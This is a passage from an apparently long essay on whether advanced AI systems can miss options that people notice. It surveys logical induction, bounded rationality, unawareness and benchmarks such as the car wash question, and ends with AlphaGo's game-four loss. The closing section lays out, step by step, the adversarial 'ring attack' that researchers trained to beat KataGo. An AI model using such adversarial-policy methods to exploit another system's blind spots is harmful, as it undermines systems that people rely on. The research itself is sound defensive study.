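The agent has a concept of the coach and has generated the option of taking it. It has reasoned correctly from its prior, but the prior leads it to rate the coach so low that it never gets on. A person in the same position would probably get on the coach one day to see what happened.

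Leike and Hutter regard this prior as unnatural, and it is hard to see why anyone would build a system with it, but nobody has found a principled way to rule such priors out. It isn't enough to require that a programming language can imitate some ordinary reference language with a short translation program, because even a language that makes the agent give hell a hundred times the weight of everything else can meet this requirement with a translation program of only seven bits. Requiring that the reference language can imitate the proposed language with a short program would be harder to satisfy, but somebody would still have to choose the reference language.

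A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that sometimes tries things just to learn about them, and its average performance approaches the best possible whatever language we choose. Leike and Hutter object that this agent has to explore far too much, including actions it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that could be destroyed has good reason not to try everything, so it may never learn that an option that seemed dangerous was harmless.

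### Covering only what people notice

To satisfy the coverage claim, a superintelligence would only have to list the plans people notice, which are far fewer than all possible plans. Someone who considers one idea every ten seconds gets through 30 in five minutes. If all eight billion people alive did this, they would have at most 240 billion ideas between them, and a computer that examined a million a second would finish the list in under three days. Finding each idea also takes little computation, since a human brain did it within minutes.

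This reply greatly weakens the argument from the table's arithmetic, but the computer doesn't have the list of the friend's 30 ideas. They are scattered among perhaps 10^26 possible plans, and the hard part is knowing where to look.

If the system ranks plans by how promising they look at first glance and examines a million a second from the top, it gets through 300 million in five minutes. It will therefore reach the friend's thirtieth idea in that time as long as it ranks the idea in its top 300 million, which can be up to ten million times lower than the friend ranked it.

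A search can use up that margin quickly. If the system goes through plans in order of description length, each extra bit doubles the time needed to reach a plan. An idea that takes 24 more bits to describe in the system's language than in the friend's would fall outside the margin, and 24 bits is three characters of text. A million plans a second is also optimistic if examining a plan means looking up a timetable. At ten plans a second, the system would examine only 3,000 in five minutes, and seven extra bits would be enough to make it miss the idea.

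The designers couldn't supply the list in advance either, because it depends on the person and the situation. One person might think of the coach and another of a neighbour with a motorbike, and on a Sunday, when the coach isn't running, both would think of other options. So the system would have to work out what people would think of in each situation, perhaps by simulating them or by asking a language model the same question many times.

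Such a method could be excellent and still not guarantee that the system never overlooks a human idea. Suppose it finds each human idea with a probability of 99.99 per cent. Across 1,000 situations with 30 human ideas each, it would miss about three of the 30,000 ideas on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses none is about 5 per cent. Most of the missed ideas would probably be poor, so the system could still satisfy the performance claim in all 1,000 situations.

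Sometimes a system should stop looking even though it knows it may have missed something. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that do this by satisficing, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains as deliberating until they find a solution that reaches a preset level, and then stopping. A more sophisticated agent would compare the likely gain from further thought with what it would lose by continuing. Suppose the cousin's car has broken down and System B has found the hired car, worth 6 points. Each further minute of thinking loses Ana 0.1 points and has a 2 per cent chance of finding a plan worth 3 points more. Another minute would gain 0.06 points on average, less than the 0.1 lost, so System B is right to stop.

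System B will overlook the coach, which the friend thinks of right away. She isn't a better thinker than System B, but this time the right idea happened to come easily to her. A superintelligence would search for much longer, but it would still stop at some point, and someone may happen to know of a plan it would have found soon after.

### Patterns that a limited reasoner must eventually learn

No real agent can examine everything, so mathematicians have asked what a limited agent can guarantee. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies this for beliefs about mathematics. For example, anyone with enough time could work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but a reasoner who hasn't had the time still needs a sensible estimate of the probability, which here is about 10 per cent.

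Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent is a price of 10 cents. Traders buy and sell these shares. Each trader is a reasonably fast computer program, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. They prove that a computer could reason this way.

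Such a reasoner has to learn any pattern that a fast program can spot. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, explains why. Suppose every statement in a long series is true, and a simple program can recognize the series, but the reasoner keeps pricing the statements at 60 cents. A trader can buy a share in each new statement and make 40 cents every time, so its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor doesn't allow this, so its prices for the series must approach a dollar.

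This comes close to a proof of epistemic efficiency, the property of having no errors that others can predict. In the long run, no fast method can keep detecting a bias in the reasoner's estimates if either the proportion of true statements in the series converges or the reasoner learns how earlier cases turned out before judging later ones. If neither condition holds, Garrabrant and colleagues say its estimates might be pure guesswork.

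But the guarantee applies only in the long run. "Logical Induction" notes that we could completely ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day, for instance by setting every probability to zero, and it would still be a logical inductor. Traders could profit that day, but only by a limited amount. The same is true of any finite number of bad days, so the guarantee doesn't cover any particular day.

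Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources and that they have only poor bounds on how quickly it learns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. The algorithm also makes no decisions, including decisions about what to think about, which is where System B went wrong.

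### Suggestions that an agent must eventually try

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions. Its agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite list of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each choice. The agent has a large set of advisers, called hypotheses. For each decision, every adviser recommends an option and promises a specific reward. The agent also estimates its own reward.

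Under this definition, the agent is rational if it meets two conditions. First, its own estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if an adviser keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing that adviser by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the adviser only if the rewards fall further and further short of what the adviser promised.

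The proof that a computer can meet these conditions uses an auction before each decision. Advisers bid for the right to choose, and none can bid more than it has in its account. The winner pays its bid and keeps whatever reward the agent then receives, so advisers that promise too much run out of money. Every adviser also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but slowly enough that the total each adviser receives from it grows without limit. An adviser with no money can therefore always save up for another chance.

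Suppose this agent plans Ana's journey every week, and every adviser's account starts empty. Adviser 1 always recommends the hired car and correctly promises 0.6. Adviser 10 recommends the coach and correctly promises 0.9, and none of the others promises more than 0.6. Once adviser 10 has saved slightly more than 0.6, it will win an auction. The agent will take the coach and earn 0.9, which goes into adviser 10's account. After that single trial, adviser 10 can afford to win every auction, so the agent will always take the coach.

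How long the agent takes to reach that trial depends on the allowances. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which adviser *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Under this rule, adviser 10 waits about 6 × 10^25 rounds. If we replace *n* with its square root, the rule still satisfies all their requirements, but the wait falls to about 950 rounds. Both agents are rational by the same definition. So the theory guarantees that the agent will eventually try the coach, but it sets almost no limit on how long that takes.

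One of their results is close to the performance claim. Suppose every decision includes an option guaranteed to give a reward of at least some amount *L*, and a fast program can identify both the option and *L*. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of *L*. If the friend's knowledge of coaches amounts to such a program, the agent will eventually do as well as the friend on average.

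However, an agent can miss an option infinitely many times without affecting its long-run average. If it misses the coach in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for ever, the misses become too rare to change the average. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agent need not behave well "out-of-the-box". They also say that nobody could produce a theory of how best to use a given amount of computing power on every problem.

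The agent also has to do more computation than the advisers it learns from. If it covers every adviser that can run within a certain time limit, it can't itself run within that limit. This shouldn't be much of a problem for a superintelligence when the advisers are people, since it would have far more computing power than they do. Learning by trial and error would be a bigger problem. The agent can recover from a disappointing coach journey, but if the decision is whether to release a virus or attack a rival, the first trial may be the only one, and a theorem about the long run doesn't help.

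### Options that the agent has no words for

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that each decision comes with a list of options written in some fixed language. Every method of enumeration needs something similar, because a system can only go through the possibilities it can express. If a planner's language has words for trains and cars but not for coaches, it can complete its search without considering the coach.

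A sufficiently basic language can express any option, but it makes the search hopelessly long. Suppose the planner acts by sending messages written with the 26 letters of the alphabet and spaces. Its possible messages include "one seat on the noon coach", whether or not it has any concept of a coach. But there are about 10^37 messages of that length, and a planner without the concept would have no reason to send this one rather than any other. Concepts shorten the search by grouping actions into meaningful plans, but they leave out any plan for which the planner has no concept. AIXI avoids this dilemma by considering every program that could describe its world, which also makes it impossible to run.

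Unawareness of this kind is easy to lose sight of, because the usual mathematical models of knowledge leave no room for it. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved this in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998). A standard model begins with a complete list of the ways the world might be, called states, and describes what an agent knows by specifying which states she can rule out. They make three assumptions about what it means for Ana to be unaware of the coach:

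1. She doesn't know that there is a coach, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
2. She is also unaware of her own unawareness.
3. She can never know that she is unaware of the coach in particular, because to know this she would have to think of it.

If Ana is unaware of the coach, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. By the first assumption, she then doesn't know the statement "Ana doesn't know that she is unaware of the coach." But by the third assumption, this statement is true in every state. Agents in a standard model know everything that is true in every state, so Ana does know it. This contradiction means that nobody in a standard model can be unaware of anything.

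People often describe a superintelligence as an agent that assigns probabilities to all possible states of the world and picks the action with the best expected result. That description assumes the agent is aware of every possibility, so it can't be evidence that a real machine would be.

The history of science suggests that very intelligent people often fail to think of important possibilities. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. One of his main examples is Charles Darwin, who thought that all parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never thought of the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from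 the same hereditary material, which the parent's body passes on but doesn't make.

Stanford's cases mostly involve ideas that nobody had at the time, so they don't directly show that a superior mind will miss what an ordinary person sees. For that, someone else must already have the concept, as Gregor Mendel did. He published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, two years before Darwin published his own theory of heredity, and as far as historians can tell Darwin never read them. If a machine were trained on most of what people have written, its training data would include Mendel's paper. If it lacked a concept that some person had, that concept would probably be unwritten or only a few weeks old. Such a machine is more likely to overlook an option because it fails to think of something it already understands than because it lacks a concept.

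## How people and language models come up with options

A mind that understands many things still has to think of the right one at the right moment. People do this by ignoring most of what they could do, which rules out bad options but sometimes a good one too. The same is true of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

### Why experts consider so few options

Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003), in *Take the First*, showed handball players video clips of attacks that froze just before the player with the ball had to decide what to do. The participants named the first option that came to mind, listed any others they could think of, and then picked the best. They usually listed only two or three. Experts rated the earlier options better, on average, than the later ones. Longer lists also tended to go with worse final choices, because participants sometimes gave up a good first idea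 for a weaker later one.

The first idea tends to be good because of what the player has learned. In their review *How We Know What Not to Think*, Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman (2019) concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and two colleagues then ran nine experiments on where this sense of value comes from. Participants tended to think of options that had been valuable in the past, even when that past value was irrelevant to the present task. They then compared the few options they had thought of by what mattered for the present task.

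A person can evaluate options well and still choose badly, because the options that come to mind tend to be ones that worked before. Ana has taken trains to most places she has been, so when she is in a railway station, trains come to mind first. A coach may be unusually good today, but that can't affect her choice until she thinks of taking one.

An option that comes to mind early can also keep people from noticing a better one. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known pattern that takes five moves and a less familiar sequence that takes three. The players found the familiar mate, then looked for a shorter one without success. They said they were looking for other ideas, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the mate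 they had already found. When the experimenters altered the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move mate.

System B, the planner that missed the coach, stopped looking once it found the lift, whereas the chess players kept looking and still missed the better move. In a companion paper, Bilalić and his colleagues estimated that the familiar solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker. But the effect was smaller in stronger players, which is some reason to expect that a superintelligence would be less affected.

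### Whether more computation helps

A handball player doesn't have time to consider every possible throw. An efficient search has to leave options out, so even a better mind than ours would do so. A faster machine can consider a much longer list, though, which will include many options that a person would have left out.

A longer list of options is useful only if the machine can evaluate them. Suppose a planner has one good option, and errors in its estimates give each bad option a 2 per cent chance of looking better than the good one. With three bad options, the chance that at least one looks better is 6 per cent. With a hundred, it is 87 per cent. This may partly explain what happened to the handball players with long lists, and a machine that generates options faster than it can check them would have the same problem.

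The chess experiment suggests another limit. Extra time did little for the players because they spent it on the same few squares, even though they sincerely believed they were looking elsewhere. More computation helps most when it leads the search to new options, and a searcher can't always tell whether it is doing that.

### Sampling plans from a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks unlikely tokens. If we ask the same model for a plan several times, we will therefore get different plans. Any plan that words can express has some chance of appearing, unless the program discards the least likely tokens.

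Suppose a plan appears in a single sample with probability *p*. The chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per sample | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

Repeated sampling therefore works very well for finding a plan that the model produces occasionally, but even a thousand samples will nearly always miss a plan that the model almost never produces.

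The formula assumes that every sample has the same chance of success and that we know what it is. In practice, people tend to know only an average over many problems, and that average can be misleading. Suppose that on half of all problems a model mentions the best plan in 2 per cent of its samples, and that on the other half it never does. The average is 1 per cent, but a hundred samples will find the best plan on only 43 per cent of problems, not the 63 per cent the formula gives. More samples can't raise this above 50 per cent. If the model misreads a problem in the same way every time, rewording the question or asking a different model may help more than sampling again.

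When a model lists twenty ideas in one reply, it also writes each idea after seeing the earlier ones, so an early idea can draw later ones towards it, much as the five-move mate did.

Somebody still has to recognise the good plan. Taking the most common answer doesn't work when the good answer is rare. Suppose a hundred samples contain one good plan and 99 bad ones, and a checker approves the good plan and 5 per cent of the bad ones. It will approve about six plans, of which one is good. This matters less for mathematical proofs and for computer programs with good tests, because they can be checked reliably. There is no such check for a plan to get Ana to the wedding before she sets off.

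### Finding a move on an open board

In the board game Go, the task in a life-and-death problem is to find a move that saves or kills a group of stones. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, gave language models 600 of these problems in two versions. The model chose from four moves that included a correct one in the first version, and had to find a correct move on the board without any options in the second. For comparison, they tested KataGo, a Go program that is far stronger than people but misjudges some positions that amateurs understand, and allowed it only a small search.

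| System | Easy, four choices | Easy, open board | Hard, four choices | Hard, open board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31% | 2% | 29% | 2% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Every system did worse on the open board. Bai and colleagues infer that many models have some knowledge of the shapes on the board but struggle to organise their own search. The researchers examined the models' written reasoning to see which moves they considered and how much effort they spent on each. On the open board, the models often left out the correct move, or neglected it while making shallow checks of other moves. Stronger models proposed the correct move earlier and stayed with it for longer.

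Guessing is a simpler explanation for part of the drop, because a random guess among four moves is right a quarter of the time. If we assume that a model either knows the move or guesses, Kimi K2.5's 52 per cent on easy problems means that it knew about 36 per cent of the answers. Its fall to 28 per cent on the open board is then about 8 points rather than 24. On the hard problems, the same correction leaves Kimi K2.5 with about 12 per cent even when the right move is one of the four choices, so its main difficulty there is judging moves.

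Bai and colleagues also found that some models failed for reasons unrelated to search, such as misreading coordinates or losing track of where the stones were. For some commercial models, the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning, which might leave out a move that the model had briefly considered. The results are good evidence that language models sometimes don't consider the correct move at all, but they don't show how often this causes a wrong answer.

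### Puzzles that only one side solves

Word puzzles allow a more direct comparison with people. Each puzzle in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gives three clues that point to different meanings of one Dutch word. One set of clues describes a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname and the Dutch word for both an egg liqueur and a lawyer. A solver has to come up with candidates for one clue and test them against the other two.

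Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and answered correctly 54 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 69.9 per cent with reasoning switched off and 88.8 per cent with its highest reasoning setting, which uses more computation. GPT-4.1 had scored 59.2 per cent only fifteen months earlier.

van Noord and Voors also sorted the puzzles by how many of the three people had solved them, and this gives a rough measure of coverage. On the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 72.5 per cent of the time. But on the 57 puzzles that all three people solved, it still gave a wrong answer 4.7 per cent of the time. On all 157 puzzles that at least one person solved, its error rate works out at about 7 per cent. The model was far better than any of the people, and between them they still found some answers that it did not.

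In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol left seven puzzles unanswered and another model from the same family left 17, because they ran out of tokens. Van Noord and Voors found that the models had mostly kept returning to the same few answers, so more tokens would have been little help. In most of its other mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol settled for an answer that fitted only two of the three clues.

A solver can also write down the right answer and then reject it. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, found this with Japanese children's riddles, many of which depend on puns or on taking written characters apart. They took four models whose reasoning they could read and searched the reasoning behind each wrong answer for the correct one. It appeared in 5 per cent of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39 per cent for Grok 4. If Grok 4 had settled on the right answer each time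 it wrote it down, its score would have risen from 37 to 62 per cent.

That is probably too generous, because Mizumoto and colleagues counted a case whenever the words of the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning before the final line, even if the model had only mentioned them in passing. Still, the correct answer was often available for the model to evaluate. System A, for example, considered the coach but rated it too low.

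People solved 52.9 per cent of the riddles on average, but their scores clustered at zero and 100 per cent. Models built for reasoning averaged 17.6 per cent and other models 7.6 per cent. These figures are somewhat dated, since the newest of the 38 models was GPT-5, from 2025. It also did best, scoring close to the human average.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

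A model that recommends walking has overlooked a consideration, which is that the car has to make the journey too. It hasn't failed to generate an option, because the question already includes both walking and driving.

Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that provides access to AI models. Asked once, 11 models chose driving. Asked ten times each, only five chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never chose it.

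Wunderlich concludes that the right answer isn't accessible to these 33 models. Ten failures aren't enough to show this, because a model that is right one time in ten will fail ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time. For models that were right in some runs but not all, the effect of sampling again depends on how often they are right. GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten, so a vote among many of its answers would usually come out right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four, so a vote would usually lower its accuracy.

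Some models correctly answered that you should drive, but not because the car has to be at the car wash. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, argued on its first run that driving is cleaner because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the ten later runs it made the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but still chose walking.

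Some people also get this question wrong. Wunderlich reports that when the survey platform Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, 71.5 per cent chose driving, the correct answer. Only seven of the 53 models did better. The human figure comes from a vendor's web page, not a controlled study, and we don't know how carefully people read a question they could answer by pressing one of two buttons. But it casts doubt on Wunderlich's remark that any human knows the answer instinctively.

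### How distance and purpose affect the answer

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what the models were responding to. Using seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that understood the problem would recommend driving to the car wash just as firmly at every distance.

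None of the seven models behaved like that. As the distance grew, each model's preference for walking faded in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop. Washing a car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, which usually wasn't enough to outweigh the preference for walking short distances. At 10 metres, for example, a model called Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 450 to 1. For the car wash, the odds were much lower but still favoured walking by about 11 to 1. The six models that failed the original question switched to driving only at distances of between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

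The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so the purpose of the trip needed to have only a small effect to change its answer to driving. If it had been tested only on the car wash question, it would have appeared to understand the problem.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing either the distance or the purpose with other words, to see which change affected the answer more. According to the project page for an earlier version of *The Model Says Walk*, the distance had 9 to 38 times as much influence as the purpose. In the current version, this range holds for the six failing models only when the replacement contradicts the original, such as "buy a coffee" in place of getting the car washed. When the replacement is vague, the ratio for the same models is between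 1.2 and 19. Li and colleagues now treat the comparison as qualitative, since the distance usually has more influence but nobody can say how many times more.

### Testing whether a model noticed

The same researchers wrote a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with 500 similar prompts. In each of the main prompts, an obvious attraction such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with an unstated requirement. A nearby shop may be closed, for instance, or may not offer the service. Across 14 models, the average score on these prompts was 84.2 per cent. It fell to 61.5 per cent when the unstated requirement was that an object had to be present, as with the car.

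The earlier version reported that no model scored above 74.6 per cent. A model got credit for a prompt only if it was right in all ten attempts, and some prompts had no hidden requirement, so that figure measured something else.

A high score on such prompts may still mean little. A model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right without having thought about the car. We can catch it by asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the requirement. If *A* is how often a model chooses the option that the requirement calls for when it applies, and *R* is how often it chooses that option when the requirement doesn't apply, then the useful measure is

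*S* = *A* − *R*.

A model that ignores the requirement scores 0 whatever it prefers, and a perfect one scores 1. Rounded figures for some of the ten models they tested are:

| | *A* | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

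Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement that applied, but it often acted on requirements that didn't. Nine of the ten models scored lower than people did, although the human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which people largely agreed. Questions that depended on an object being present were again the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

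### What hints and instructions change

If a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it, a hint should help. In the earlier version, a small hint raised scores by an average of 15.3 points. Li and colleagues have since pointed out that their more explicit prompts also changed the question. One asked how to get the car to the car wash, which almost states the answer.

Their 100 pairs allow a cleaner test. They added a clause stating the requirement, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, and compared its effect with that of a similar but irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points and two other models' scores by 11 or 12. The other seven gained at most 7 points, largely because they had seldom missed the requirement when it was unstated.

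Instructions about how to think can greatly change how often a model gets a particular question right. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no instructions, it was never right. When Jo told it to work through the situation, task, action and result, it was right 85 per cent of the time. With facts about the user's car and where it was parked, it was right only 30 per cent of the time. Jo thinks the structured instructions work because they make the model state the goal before reaching a conclusion.

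*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the improvement largely disappeared when the structured instructions were part of the kind of long prompt that a commercial product uses. Given the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be there. When they were part of a long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and in six of 20 with another.

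Li and colleagues also tried three general instructions on four models, including one to list everything that must be true for the goal to be met. Only one of the twelve combinations improved *S* reliably, and only by 0.04. Telling a model to look for hidden obstacles can also make it find ones that don't exist. When a separate instruction asked the models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 became 31 percentage points more likely to act on requirements that didn't apply.

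### Habits that don't fit the problem

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions, sorted into 20 kinds, that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to search online for a solution or phone the provider. GPT-4o got 39.7 per cent right and the later GPT-5.4 got 70.7 per cent, so newer models have overcome many of these failures. The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra thinking time, got 80.3 per cent. The models averaged 40 per cent on questions like the car wash one, which were among the hardest, and three of the 100 questions were never solved by any model.

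Extra thinking time added only about 3 points here, compared with 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Dutch puzzles. The difference makes sense if thinking longer mainly helps a model produce and check more candidates. In a Dutch puzzle, the solver can discover that a candidate is wrong because it won't fit the third clue. In the car wash question, walking looks like a good answer, and nothing prompts the model to look again. On some kinds of question, thinking longer lowered the score by 20 points or more, but each kind has only five questions, so one or two could account for the change. Tang had no formal human baseline, so the claim that people find these questions trivial is an assumption.

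*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,145 requests that nobody could fulfil. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request contains irrelevant numbers that invite a calculation, and models did worse when there were more of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had made a strong model fail, so these scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

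GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but carried out the task anyway in 44 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5 per cent. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models often answered correctly, so they had the relevant information but gave it too little weight during the task.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model tested in any of these studies, so it is not known how the models of autumn 2026 would do on the same tests. A correct answer to the original car wash question would now be weak evidence, because many people have published the question with its solution.

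Familiarity with a puzzle can even do harm. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
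|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always looked for a trick that wasn't there. People more often made the opposite mistake and took a real riddle literally. Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models had memorised each real riddle by giving them its opening words and asking them to continue it. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version. As in the chess experiment, a familiar solution made a simpler one harder to notice.

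None of the models used a thinking mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided the mistake anyway, so later models may do much better. But if the errors of people and models were unrelated, a person would be right and a model wrong on about 40 per cent of the altered riddles, and a model would be right and a person wrong on about 42 per cent of the real ones. Their overall scores were similar, 67.9 per cent for the models and 65.8 per cent for the people, even though their mistakes were very different.

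## How superhuman Go programs misjudge positions amateurs understand

In March 2016, the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost the first three games of a match against DeepMind's program AlphaGo. In the fourth, he played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two of the opponent's stones). AlphaGo replied badly, never recovered, and lost the game.

Google, which owns DeepMind, reported afterwards that the wedge at move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. That figure is an estimate of how likely a player was to choose the move, not of how good it was. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, who led the team, tweeted that AlphaGo's separate estimate of its chances of winning was still around 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo may have failed to anticipate the wedge, but it also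 misjudged the position for several moves after the wedge was played.

The wedge may not have been sound. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a Go forum discussion, one player noted that two commentators couldn't make it work if AlphaGo answered correctly. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a page from AI Sensei, which sells computer reviews of games, reports that the later program KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. If so, Lee's move worked mainly because AlphaGo misjudged it. According to the South Korean news site beSUCCESS, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, told reporters that because the program learns by playing itself, it is hard to say where the "holes in its knowledge" will be.

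### How the program chooses a move

A Go board has 361 points and a game can last more than 200 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used two neural networks to guide its search. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that a policy network reduces the number of moves to consider, and a value network predicts how likely a position is to lead to a win. KataGo uses one network for both tasks.

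The program combines these estimates with a tree search, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out in detail. The search starts from the position on the board and adds one new position at a time. Each addition uses up one visit, and the number of visits allowed per move is the program's budget. To decide which position to add, the program follows a line of play from the current position, at each turn taking the move with the highest score:

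score = *Q* + α × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average estimate for the positions already examined after that move, and *P* is the probability the network gives the move. *N* is the number of visits so far to all the moves available at that point, *n* is the number to this one, and α is a constant that controls how much the program explores. On the opponent's turns, the program does the same from the opponent's side. When the line reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages. Once the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

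The search can take a long time to try a move to which the network gives a low probability. In an invented example, suppose α is 1 and the search has spent all its visits on a favourite move with an estimate of 0.7 and a probability of 0.5, while an untried move has a provisional estimate of 0.6. If the network gives the untried move a probability of 1 in 100, the search first visits it after about 190 visits to the favourite. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, this takes about a million visits.

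This is a form of pruning. The program never rules out the unlikely move, but it may run out of visits before trying it. That could explain why AlphaGo hadn't prepared for the wedge, but not its reply at move 79, because the wedge was already on the board when that search began.

### The ring attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Otherwise it may still survive by connecting to a safe group or capturing some of the stones around it.

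Wang and colleagues trained a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It does so by getting KataGo to build a group that curves round and joins up with itself. They describe one game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits a move:

1. The attacker opens so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its own chances passes 90 per cent before move 10.
2. At move 20, the attacker begins a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead, meaning that they can't avoid capture. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
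3. From move 74, the attacker slowly encircles the ring from the outside. This takes more than a hundred moves. KataGo is strong in that area and lets many of them go unanswered.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring, and win by a huge margin, with a straightforward move. After that the ring can't escape, and KataGo loses the game.

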